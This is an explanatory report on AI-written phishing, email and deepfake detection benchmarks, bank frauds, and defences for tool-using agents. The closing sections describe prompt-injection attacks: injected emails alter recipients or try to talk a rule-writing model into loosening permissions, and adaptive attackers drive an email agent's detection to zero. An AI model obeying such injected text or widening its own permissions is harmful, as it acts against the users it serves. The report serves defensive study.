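Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign in which the attackers probably used AI to write code. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Code Used in Phishing Campaign Blocked by Microsoft* gives the details. On 18 August, the attackers used a small business's compromised account to send what looked like file-sharing notifications. They addressed the messages to the account itself and hid the real targets in the Bcc field. The attachment was named to look like a six-page PDF, but it was an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts. Opening it led to a fake CAPTCHA page, part of an attempt to steal login details.

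The code in the file used business terms to disguise what it did. Microsoft Security Copilot judged that the code was "not something a human would typically write from scratch", because it was complex, wordy and of little practical use. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft blocks phishing scam which used AI-generated code to trick users*, the signs included long-winded names for parts of the program and generic comments.

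AI's style was therefore visible in the code but not in the email's prose. That style alone is weak evidence of bad intent, since honest programmers also use AI and get the same wordy names and comments. The other features are suspicious whoever wrote the code. Few honest senders disguise a script as a PDF, and even fewer also address the email to themselves and hide the list of recipients. The filter needed these other signs because the compromised account would have helped the attackers pass sender authentication.

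### Filters on reworded phishing

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, tested three widely used filters on 600 old phishing emails. They then had GPT-4o reword the subject and body, first from an instruction alone and then with a few examples of successful rewording. The table shows how many emails each filter missed. (The detection rates in the paper do not match its own counts, so the percentages here come from the counts.)

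| Filter | Original emails | Reworded from an instruction | Reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |

Gmail missed about ten times as many emails after the more effective rewording, although it still caught four in five. On a second set of 400 fraud emails, each of the three filters missed between 1 and 4 of the originals and between 24 and 60 of the versions reworded with examples. The vendors have had two years to change these products, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The test also didn't reproduce a live attack, where a filter can learn from thousands of other recipients' mail and from the linked site.

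Afane and colleagues found that three simple classifiers became 10 to 13 points more accurate on reworded phishing when retrained on data that included similar examples, and the best reached 94.4%. But the researchers describe rewording only the phishing emails, not the legitimate ones. The classifiers may therefore have learned partly to recognise AI's style, which would make them less accurate in an office where staff write with AI.

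A 2026 student poster by Liu and Stirewalt at Washington State University reports a similar weakness. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* describes a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, which they built and tested with about 82,000 emails. The classifier caught 99.7% of ordinary phishing emails but 88.0% after a language model had rewritten them in a polished, professional style, so the share it missed rose fortyfold, from 0.3% to 12%. Adding harmless-looking words to the original emails had less effect, and the classifier still caught at least 95.9% of them. The poster gives no false-positive rate.

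### Near-perfect scores on old email

Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, asked why so much phishing still arrives when published detectors are reported to be almost perfect. They examined 100 papers and found that most relied on the same few collections of email. Most of the messages were in English and dated from before 2010, including one from 2005 that offered a holiday and a Pentium PC. Some collections also counted ordinary spam as phishing.

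The team trained six kinds of classifier on eight email collections. When the training and test emails came from the same collection, average F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. Scores fell sharply on other collections. For example, a DistilBERT classifier trained on the CEAS collection scored 1.00 on that collection but 0.67 on SpamAssassin's. The classifiers seem to have learned the peculiarities of their training collection as well as the signs of phishing.

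Pajola and colleagues then built a collection of 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German. GPT-4o mini invented companies and employees, and wrote harmless and phishing emails to suit each employee's job. Thirty people, most with some knowledge of cybersecurity, rated the quality of the phishing at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 for three older collections.

On the English part of the new collection, classifiers trained on one older collection had F1 scores between 0 and 0.73. Training on all eight raised the best score only to about 0.75. Even these scores are less impressive than they look, because 5,996 of the 11,502 English emails were phishing. A filter that flagged every email would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 52.1%, so its F1 score would be

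$$\frac{2 \times 0.521 \times 1}{0.521 + 1} \approx 0.69$$

All six classifiers trained on one of the newer collections scored between 0.69 and 0.71, which suggests that they were flagging nearly everything.

The same model wrote both the phishing and the legitimate emails in this test, so a classifier couldn't tell them apart by recognising AI's style. This makes it a better test than most of whether a classifier can judge intent. The test is also artificial, because the classifiers saw only the text, without a sender's history or a working link, and about half of the emails were phishing.

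### Language models as email classifiers

Pajola and colleagues gave the same English emails to 14 language models, with instructions but no extra training. Twelve had F1 scores of at least 0.8. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, at about 0.95, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 0.7, barely above the score of a filter that flags everything. All 14 models are now old. The language models' advantage over the classifiers suggests that they can identify an email's purpose even when the wording is unfamiliar.

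A better-known study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails. The model caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones, but only 18 of the 381 were legitimate. A model that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 18, so the test can't show that the false-positive rate is low enough for a real mailbox.

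Authorship may also have helped the model detect phishing. AI had written 301 of the 363 phishing emails, while the legitimate ones came from the researchers' own inboxes. Flagging every AI-written email would have caught 83% of the phishing, probably with few or no false positives. The abstract of the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the 381 emails and zero false positives but not the split between phishing and legitimate emails.

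The question put to the model also affects detection. Heiding and colleagues found that models detected more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was, with no increase in false positives. In an earlier study by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, an older version of Claude recognised the malicious purpose of one of four emails written by GPT-4 when asked about intent, but found all four suspicious when asked about suspicion. Four emails is a tiny sample, but a product team can easily check the finding on its own mail.

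*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested how much the operator's standing instructions matter when a model handles email by itself. Some email agents failed on more than 97% of the phishing emails when their instructions were optimised to make them fail. This is a worst case, because an outside phisher can't normally rewrite those instructions. But a detection rate applies only to the combination of model and prompt that was tested, so a vendor who changes the prompt needs to test the product again.

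Consumer chatbots can be unreliable in simpler ways. For the SANS Institute paper *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini the same 2,000 human-written emails in six separate runs. ChatGPT accepted all the emails but scored and categorised them inconsistently. Copilot processed fewer emails, but did so reliably and accurately. Gemini often returned partial or malformed answers. Staff told to paste doubtful emails into a chatbot could therefore get different advice on different days. A security product can reduce the problem by keeping the model version and answer format constant.

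The models in these tests faced fixed sets of emails. *AgentPhishing* (October 2026) tested email agents against an attacker that adjusted its instructions for generating emails over 25 rounds. The detection rate of an agent based on Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 91.7% to 0%, and the share of phishing requests it complied with rose from 8.3% to 83.3%. All four rates are multiples of 1/12, so each round may have included as few as 12 phishing emails.

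The attack was much less effective on other models. On a combined measure of success from 0 to 1, the revised instructions scored 0.95 against the original target and averaged 0.295 against the others. A second model from another developer might therefore catch some of what the first one misses. Ordinary software could also check the sender, the link and the destination of any payment.

### The source of "54% against 12%"

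Articles on AI phishing often report that 54% of people click on AI-written phishing and 12% on ordinary phishing. The figures come from the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues that also tested Claude as a detector. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing (control) | 12% |
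| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The human experts did as well as the AI, so the gap between 54% and 12% is mainly between targeted and generic email, not between AI and human writing. The control group received an adapted spam message. The experts wrote one email offering research work, which suited a group of students and researchers. The AI searched the web for each person and wrote a separate email about that person's interests.

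In groups of 25, 12% is three people and 54% is 13 or 14. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4% to 30% for the control group and 35% to 71% for the AI group, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The participants had also told the researchers their university and field and expected marketing emails as part of the study, which are advantages a criminal would not have. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have read the email.

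The study's figures on time and cost are probably more important than its click rates. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes per person, whereas the automated process cost about four cents. Criminals have always been able to write convincing personal emails, but it was seldom worth the effort unless the target was rich or powerful.

The earlier study with GPT-4, which had 112 participants, is sometimes confused with this one. In it, 30% to 44% clicked on the AI-written emails and 69% to 79% on those written with an expert method, compared with 19% to 28% for the control group. AI appears to have caught up with the experts between the two studies, but the AI in the later study also researched each target itself, so the improvement is not only in writing.

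### A larger trial

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of its security training. An automated process used each person's email address to search the web, then wrote a profile and an email, for about three cents per person. It used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, that ran on the researchers' own hardware.

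| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives the first rate as 10.0%, apparently as a share of emails sent instead of emails delivered. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate.

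That comparison exaggerates the effect because the groups were different. Only people with information about them online could receive a personalised email, but most people who received a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to six small groups of people who did have information online. Click rates in these groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged just under 6%. Compared with these groups, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, not 2.7. This comparison is fairer, but the estimate is imprecise because the groups were small.

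More information about the target did not make the attack more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles and 6.3% for those with the longest. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and drift from the person's actual work. People with longer profiles may also be more careful with email.

The researcher who wrote the personalised emails by hand, taking seven minutes over each, did more than twice as well as the AI. A stronger model might narrow that gap, as one seems to have done in the study by Heiding and colleagues. The university had warned everyone about the exercise a week before it began and regularly trains its staff, so click rates could be higher elsewhere.

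Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial filters flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. This isn't a fair estimate of how the filters would perform in a real attack, because the links led to a harmless training page and not a malicious site that the filters could detect. The university had also put the sending server on the spam filter's list of approved senders for the trial, and it is unclear from the paper whether this exemption applied to the 3,949 emails. The result does show that a filter can do little against well-written emails when it has no other evidence against the sender.

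The emails in this campaign were all different, but the researchers reused a limited set of invented senders, and they note that the senders' names would have been a reliable signal for a filter. AI can easily vary the text of thousands of emails. Buying new domains and building up a good reputation for each is slower and costs more, so attackers are likely to keep reusing domains.

### Eighteen thousand emails that nobody received

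In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated more than 18,000 personalised phishing emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram users. They did not send the emails. Language models and human volunteers rated them more personal and believable than about 4,000 real phishing emails, and the volunteers were also less suspicious of the generated ones.

These ratings can't be converted into click rates, since someone asked to judge an email reads it more carefully than someone clearing an inbox. Real phishing is also mostly generic, so the comparison again combines the effects of AI and personalisation.

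The study is more useful for showing how little information an attacker needs. Ten to fifteen posts provided most of what the models could use. A typical email contained only one or two true details about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the models made up most of the other names and places. A careful recipient might notice that a colleague or event mentioned in the email doesn't exist. A filter could also check some of these details, for instance by comparing a colleague's name with the staff directory.

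Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also tested defences, which check the request a criminal types into an AI model before any email is written. These could help an AI provider refuse to write phishing emails, but they don't protect recipients if the criminal uses a privately run model, like the one Czybik and colleagues used.

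## Can software detect a cloned voice or a faked video call?

Software can detect many cloned voices and faked videos, but it does much worse on material from real life than on the recordings used to develop it. The best entry in a large 2024 contest for voice detectors had an error rate of 2.6%. On suspicious clips that people found online that year, no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, and free ones did little better than guessing. Public tests on live calls are still rare and small. A detector also has to be running when the fake is used. In a €95 million fraud on an Italian bank in February 2026, criminals reportedly cloned a voice for one phone call, but a voice detector could not have caught the rest of the deception.

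### What software can look for

Most detectors are classifiers trained on real and synthetic recordings. They learn to recognize traces left by the software that made the fake, such as a seam around a swapped face, an unnatural pattern in a sound's frequencies or a face that flickers between frames. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) points out that each trace depends on how a particular generation of software makes its fakes, and that newer software leaves fewer traces.

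Other detectors look for signs of a live person, such as natural blinking, a steady gaze or the slight changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat. Ho and colleagues report that high-resolution generators can now imitate these signs.

A challenge is a request for the person on camera to do something that a live fake may handle badly, like turning sideways or putting a hand over the face. A video made in advance can't respond to an unexpected request, but a live face swap can because it copies the movements of the criminal in front of the camera. So the software has to check both that the person moved and that the picture showed no faults during the movement.

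Signed origin records help honest people show where a recording came from. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches signed information about a file's origin when it creates the file. Re-encoding the file or capturing it from a screen can remove that information, so a missing record is only weak evidence that a file is fake. An intact record shows where a file came from, but not whether someone is using it to deceive.

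Some phone features check the conversation for signs of a scam instead of analyzing the sound of the voice. Google's Scam Detection, for example, uses a model on Pixel phones to warn users during a call that resembles a known scam. Ho and colleagues propose checking whether the caller has the authority they claim, whether the request fits normal procedure, and whether the caller keeps adding pressure. In their invented example, a supposed chief executive asks for an urgent, secret transfer, skips the approval form and refuses to let the employee consult the finance director.

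This approach could also catch a human impersonator. But real emergencies are urgent too, and real acquisitions are often secret. Ho and colleagues say it is an open question whether such signals can reliably separate deceptive calls from legitimate ones.

### The equal error rate

A voice detector gives each recording a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. The **equal error rate** (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common:

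$$\mathrm{EER} = \text{false-positive rate} = 1 - \text{detection rate}$$

A detector with an EER of 2.59% can therefore miss 2.59% of fakes while wrongly flagging 2.59% of genuine recordings. That may sound good enough for a call centre. But if 1 call in 1,000 is fake, the precision at that threshold is only

$$\frac{0.9741 \times 0.001}{0.9741 \times 0.001 + 0.0259 \times 0.999} \approx 3.6\%$$

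or about 27 false alarms for every fake caught. The call centre would probably choose a more lenient threshold and accept that it will miss more fakes. The EER doesn't show how many more.

### ASVspoof 5

The 2.59% comes from ASVspoof 5, the fifth in a series of contests for voice detectors. The test set contained 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake clips (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). The fakes came from 16 kinds of attack, none of which appeared in the training data. Contributors had tuned their cloning systems against stand-in detectors, and some clips also went through a filter designed to mislead detectors. The organisers then passed many of the clips, both real and fake, through codecs, software that compresses sound for storage or transmission. Some codecs simulated the narrow frequency range of an ordinary phone line.

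| System | EER |
|---|---|
| Best entry using outside data | 2.59% |
| Best entry using only the contest's training data | 8.61% |
| AASIST, an older detector | 29.12% |
| RawNet2, an older detector | 36.04% |

The two older detectors had done well on data from earlier contests. Most of the best entries used large speech models already trained on other recordings, which seems to help more than anything else in the results.

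The contest also exposed a problem that the EER hides. The organisers ranked entries by a cost, assuming that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a genuine clip. With $F$ as the false-positive rate and $M$ as the share of fakes missed, this works out as

$$\text{cost} = 1.9F + M$$

A detector that accepts everything has an error score of 1. The winning entry scored 0.075 at its best possible threshold, which the organisers found using the correct answers. At the fixed threshold implied by the organisers' assumptions, it accepted every fake, so its score was 1.0.

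This doesn't make the winner a bad detector, because Wang and colleagues encouraged but didn't require entrants to scale their scores to suit that threshold. But a customer who installed it with that setting would have had no protection. The third-place entry, with an EER of 3.42%, had a cost of 0.14 at the same setting and would have been a much better purchase.

Public research bodies in several countries supported the work. Pindrop, which sells voice detection, was one of two companies that sponsored the workshop.

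### Fakes from real circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses fakes that people came across in 2024 and flagged as suspicious on social media or sent to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, whereas contest organisers make their own. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Camp.org, a charitable funder, supported the work.

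The table compares the best free detector of each kind on its developers' own test data and on the new collection. These scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of 22 commercial models, in the versions available in December 2024.

| Material | Best free detector, original data | Same detector, new collection | Best commercial detector, accuracy |
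|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their published scores for individual video detectors imply a smaller fall of about 41%. Retraining the free detectors on part of the collection brought the best ones to 75% accuracy on video and 86% on audio, close to the commercial products. That suggests the vendors' main advantage is more recent training data, not a better method.

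The audio figures are probably too high. When the labelling team couldn't trace a clip's source, it labelled the clip fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it, so fakes that fool most commercial detectors were less likely to be labelled fake. But people mostly submitted material they couldn't judge themselves, which makes the collection harder than a random sample of videos or calls.

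Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Free video detectors lost about 21 points of accuracy on clips that appeared to come from newer video generators. Even after retraining, audio detectors were 18 points less accurate on clips with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes, and 8 points less accurate on clips with background noise. A criminal can easily add either to a call. The retrained detectors were also 7 points less accurate on languages other than English.

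A detector can also depend too much on the faces it was trained on. *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes one that was trained on celebrities and did much worse on other people. This matters for fraud because criminals imitate finance directors more often than film stars.

Newer tests also found weaknesses in detectors. *Fit for Purpose?* found that no academic or government detector reached an AUROC of 0.75 on real political deepfakes. Paid tools did better, but simple changes to a video could still fool them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites two more tests. On Chameleon, a set of images realistic enough to deceive people, the scores of state-of-the-art detectors fell towards chance. In a benchmark from Sumsub, an identity-checking company, simple changes to quality defeated most open-source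 detectors.

### What a phone line does to the evidence

A codec saves bandwidth by discarding details that listeners won't miss, but a detector may need some of those details. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) measured the effect on a simple classifier that used 36 properties of speech. Its equal error rate (EER) rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the codecs in the test didn't match those in training. The EER of a version that used only four properties, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but that still left it almost as inaccurate as the first.

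Newer neural codecs can make a genuine caller's voice arrive partly synthetic. The codec sends a compact description of the speech, and a neural network at the other end rebuilds the sound from it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found more detection errors at lower bitrates, though the type of error depended on the codec. Two codecs mainly made genuine speech look fake, which would cause false alarms about honest callers with poor connections, while a third made fakes harder to recognise.

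The obvious remedy, training detectors on speech that a codec has rebuilt, can backfire. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a study funded by the US National Science Foundation, found that detectors trained this way were the most fragile of all. They had learned to treat a codec's traces as evidence of forgery, so they misclassified genuine calls that contained the same traces.

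### Commercial voice detectors in 2026

The most visible new test of commercial products is a benchmark of 4,524 clips by Podonos, a voice AI company, which keeps the correct answers secret. Ahmed's *Audio deepfake detection benchmark results* says that it first covered four commercial and four open-source systems, in May 2026. Ahmed is the chief executive of Resemble AI, which had a detector in the benchmark, but fairly criticizes the industry's usual figure of 99% because each vendor chooses its own test clips and threshold, and may have trained its detector on the same clips.

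Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reports 96.75% accuracy for one vendor, Aurigin, which would be about 147 mistakes on 4,524 clips. By November, another vendor, Neural Defend, had taken first place, which it announced in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026).

According to Neural Defend's paper, Podonos used to run some of the commercial systems itself through the vendors' online services, but every new commercial result now comes from a file of predictions that the vendor produces and submits. Keeping the answers secret stops vendors from simply copying them, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictions came from the system customers get, or that nobody at the company listened to the difficult clips. Nothing suggests that Neural Defend or Aurigin did anything improper, though an outsider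 can't rule it out from the scores.

The benchmark also includes two versions of the same clips that are much closer to the audio a call centre receives. One imitates landlines, older mobile networks and internet calls, and the other imitates 4G and 5G calls. Podonos keeps secret which codec it applied to which clip. As of November 2026 it had published no results for either version, so the leaderboard ranks detectors on sound that is cleaner than a phone call.

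A vendor can also improve its apparent accuracy by changing what counts as an answer. In a small test by NPR (2024), the company behind AI Voice Detector changed its thresholds. With the new thresholds, the tool got five clips wrong and returned "inconclusive" for 32. The company also removed a claim of more than 90% accuracy from its website. An inconclusive result is less misleading than a wrong one, but it doesn't help an employee who has to decide whether to trust a caller.

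### A test with live face swaps

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, ran one of the few tests in which people faked their video live. Six volunteers recorded 36 sessions as themselves and 72 with a face swap, using two free programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. A virtual camera, software that acts as a webcam, fed the fake into the call. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine random requests. The detector had not been trained on output from either program. Brno University of Technology, where the researchers work, paid for the project.

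While people sat still, the detector's AUROC for whole sessions was 0.878. Averaging its scores over all the requested movements raised this to 0.988. Part of the gain may come from having more video to average, since the first figure uses one short segment and the second uses several. The results for single requests, which avoid most of this problem, show smaller improvements.

| Request | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
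|---|---|---|
| Sit still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Do two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With only six volunteers, most of these differences could be chance. The clearest difference is that covering the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than sitting still did. The researchers had switched on an optional FaceFusion feature that keeps a hand in front of the swapped face looking natural. They didn't repeat the test with it off, so they can't be sure that it caused the difference. Still, the common advice to expose a deepfake by waving a hand in front of the face may already be out of date.

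People also typically took longer to complete a request when using a fake: 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion, compared with 3.1 seconds as themselves. Delay alone separated fake sessions from real ones with an AUROC of 0.732 when measured over whole sessions. Some of the delay came from the software and the virtual camera, so a faster computer might reduce it, and a bad connection could make an honest person look slow. Firc and colleagues also left out sessions that timed out and did not count them.

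The complete system missed 2 of the 72 attacks but rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. A bank that opens accounts by video could perhaps send one honest customer in nine to a branch. An employee would find it much harder to get the chief executive to turn left and cover one eye, and a criminal posing as the chief executive can refuse.

### How well do people do without help?

Software probably does this badly, at least with voices. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, argues that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". This is a deepfake researcher's judgement, not a measured error rate. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2023 study across several countries as evidence that people can no longer tell whether media is AI-generated.

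Trained analysts seem to do much better when they have time. In Chandra and colleagues' study, a team searched for the original source of each clip, checked fact-checkers' articles and looked for signs such as lips out of step with the words. When the team's leader rechecked a sample, the leader's labels differed from the originals for 7% to 9% of items. The researchers infer that human analysts are at least 90% accurate, but that doesn't quite follow, because two people using the same method can agree on a wrong answer. The team also excluded every item it couldn't decide. And an employee on a live call can't stop to trace the original footage.

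### A video call in Hong Kong

The best-known fraud by faked video hit the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024 and cost it about $25 million. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recounts that an employee received a message about a confidential transaction and was suspicious of it. The employee was then invited to a video conference, where a deepfake of the finance chief confirmed and authorised the request.

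Detection software could have helped here, because the criminals used the video to overcome a doubt that the employee already had, and a warning during the call might have brought the doubt back. An unexpected request to turn sideways could have exposed a recording, though perhaps not a live face swap. Either the warning or the request would have had to come before the employee sent the money. Ho and colleagues argue that tests should measure the share of attacks stopped before the victim complies, instead of the share of clips classified correctly.

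### Eleven transfers from an Italian bank

The fraud against Fideuram, the private bank of the Intesa Sanpaolo group, began on 23 February 2026. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives dates and amounts from a Milan court's seizure order. The account of the cloned voice comes from Il Post, which relies on the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, and from two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The bank declined to comment. The table combines these accounts.

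| What happened | What software could have checked |
|---|---|
| Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, got a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the group's chief executive, about an urgent and secret acquisition. | The unfamiliar phone number and the request |
| A caller posing as a lawyer whom Molesini knew personally confirmed the story, reportedly in a cloned voice. | The voice |
| The supposed lawyer sent a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions. | The sender's address and the documents |
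| Someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive told the head of finance, on WhatsApp, to expect a request from Molesini. | The phone number and the request |
| Molesini made the request. | Nothing fake |
| The bank sent €95.18 million abroad in eleven transfers over three days. | The payments |

A voice detector could have helped at only one of these steps, the chairman's phone call. It would have needed access to the call and had to work on compressed audio, and the chairman would have had to trust it over a voice he recognized. The head of finance then received the request from the real chairman, so a perfect deepfake detector there would have correctly reported the speaker as genuine.

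A feature that judges conversations would have had more evidence, since the first message already combined urgency, secrecy and an unfamiliar number. But it would have had to read WhatsApp messages as well as listen to calls. Neither Reuters nor Il Post mentions a forensic analysis of the call, so the caller could also have been a skilled human impersonator, and a detector of synthetic speech would not have flagged a real voice.

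The banks became suspicious because of the payments. According to Williams, the Portuguese bank that received the first transfer reported the transactions to Fideuram as suspicious on 25 February. Reuters' sources say instead that Fideuram noticed irregularities and alerted other banks. Fideuram recovered the €42.6 million it had sent to Hong Kong, and the authorities froze another €13.1 million in Portugal. That leaves about €39.5 million missing, though Reuters' sources put it at €36 million.

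il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports two cases besides Fideuram's, involving €24 million and €2 million. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* identifies the other victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank.

Ho and colleagues report that a similar attempt on Ferrari failed because the person who received the supposed executive's call asked a question that relied on shared knowledge. No detector could have asked it, and the caller would have needed the answer even with a perfect voice.

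### Fake applicants in job interviews

Criminals can also use a face swap to get hired, which could give them a company account without stealing one. Ho and colleagues describe a suspected case in Japan in 2026. The applicant withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person, and later checks linked the identity to a real executive.

Interviews suit detection software better than urgent phone calls do. The employer chooses the video system, can tell every applicant to expect a liveness check, and has days to review a doubtful result before giving anyone access. Asking an applicant to make random head movements is also less awkward than asking the boss. False positives are still a serious problem, though. If the system rejected honest applicants as often as Firc and colleagues' did, about 55 out of 500 would fail. The employer would need another way to check them, such as the in-person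 meeting that ended the Japanese case.

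## What limits the harm when an attack is not detected?

A company can limit the harm with checks whose result the attacker's text or voice cannot change. For AI systems, this means separating the model that reads untrusted material from the tools that act, giving it few permissions, and using ordinary code to approve or block each action. In a 2026 test on a small model, such rules cut the success rate of injected instructions from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks. For people, the useful checks are calling back on a known number, requiring a second approver for payments, and using a login that works only on the genuine site. Training people to recognise phishing has achieved much less. In a trial with 19,789 healthcare staff, it lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points.

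### Separating reading from acting

Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. A filter can't give that guarantee, but withholding a capability can. For example, if an assistant has no way to delete a mailbox, no email can make it delete one.

CaMeL, a research system from 2025, applies this idea to agents that use tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line:

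1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole job.
2. The second model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values that the program needs. It has no tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules.

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to find a reported phishing email and block the sender's domain. The first model writes the program without reading the email, so nothing in the email can add a step, such as deleting the report. The email could still cause the second model to return a customer's domain instead of the attacker's. A rule can prevent that mistake by accepting only a domain that the mail server has authenticated. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example in which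 an injection changes a recipient's address and CaMeL blocks the message.

On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for the same model undefended. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but it used almost three times as many tokens.

Most AgentDojo tasks suit CaMeL because an agent can plan them in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan along the way. It introduced 60 tasks that all require one, for example because a website asks for a code that arrives by email. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models. It also let no attack through, but an agent that did nothing would have the same result. The researchers had told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation,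 so the systems might do better if they could ask. Still, failing at such tasks is a serious weakness for security work, where the next step of an investigation usually depends on what the last one found.

### Fixed rules on actions

A simpler approach is to restrict what the agent can do without changing the agent itself. Microsoft advises developers to give an agent only the permissions it needs for the task and to remove each one after use. Permission to use a tool can still be too broad. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can leak sensitive data in a plausible email.

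Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the details of each action as well as the tool the agent calls. One rule might allow chat messages only to Alice, and another might allow the agent to read only the last 20 emails. Progent blocks any action that no rule allows.

The right rules depend on the task, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injected email could try to persuade that model to loosen them. To prevent this, a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the actions allowed before and after each change. If the current rules $P$ allow the set of actions $A(P)$, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only when

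$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any change that would allow something new needs approval. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test approved every such change automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the changes, the rate was 0%. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

Progent also performed poorly on the harder tasks that Li and colleagues wrote. Even with no attack, GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defence and 7% with Progent. The model that writes Progent's rules made more mistakes when there were more tools and longer jobs, until the rules blocked almost everything useful.

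### Progent against an adaptive attacker

Adaptive attacks have broken many filters, so fixed rules need to be tested against them too. Shi and colleagues tried several such attacks on Progent and report success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* repeated the test in 2026, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Its researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own tools on the same principle.

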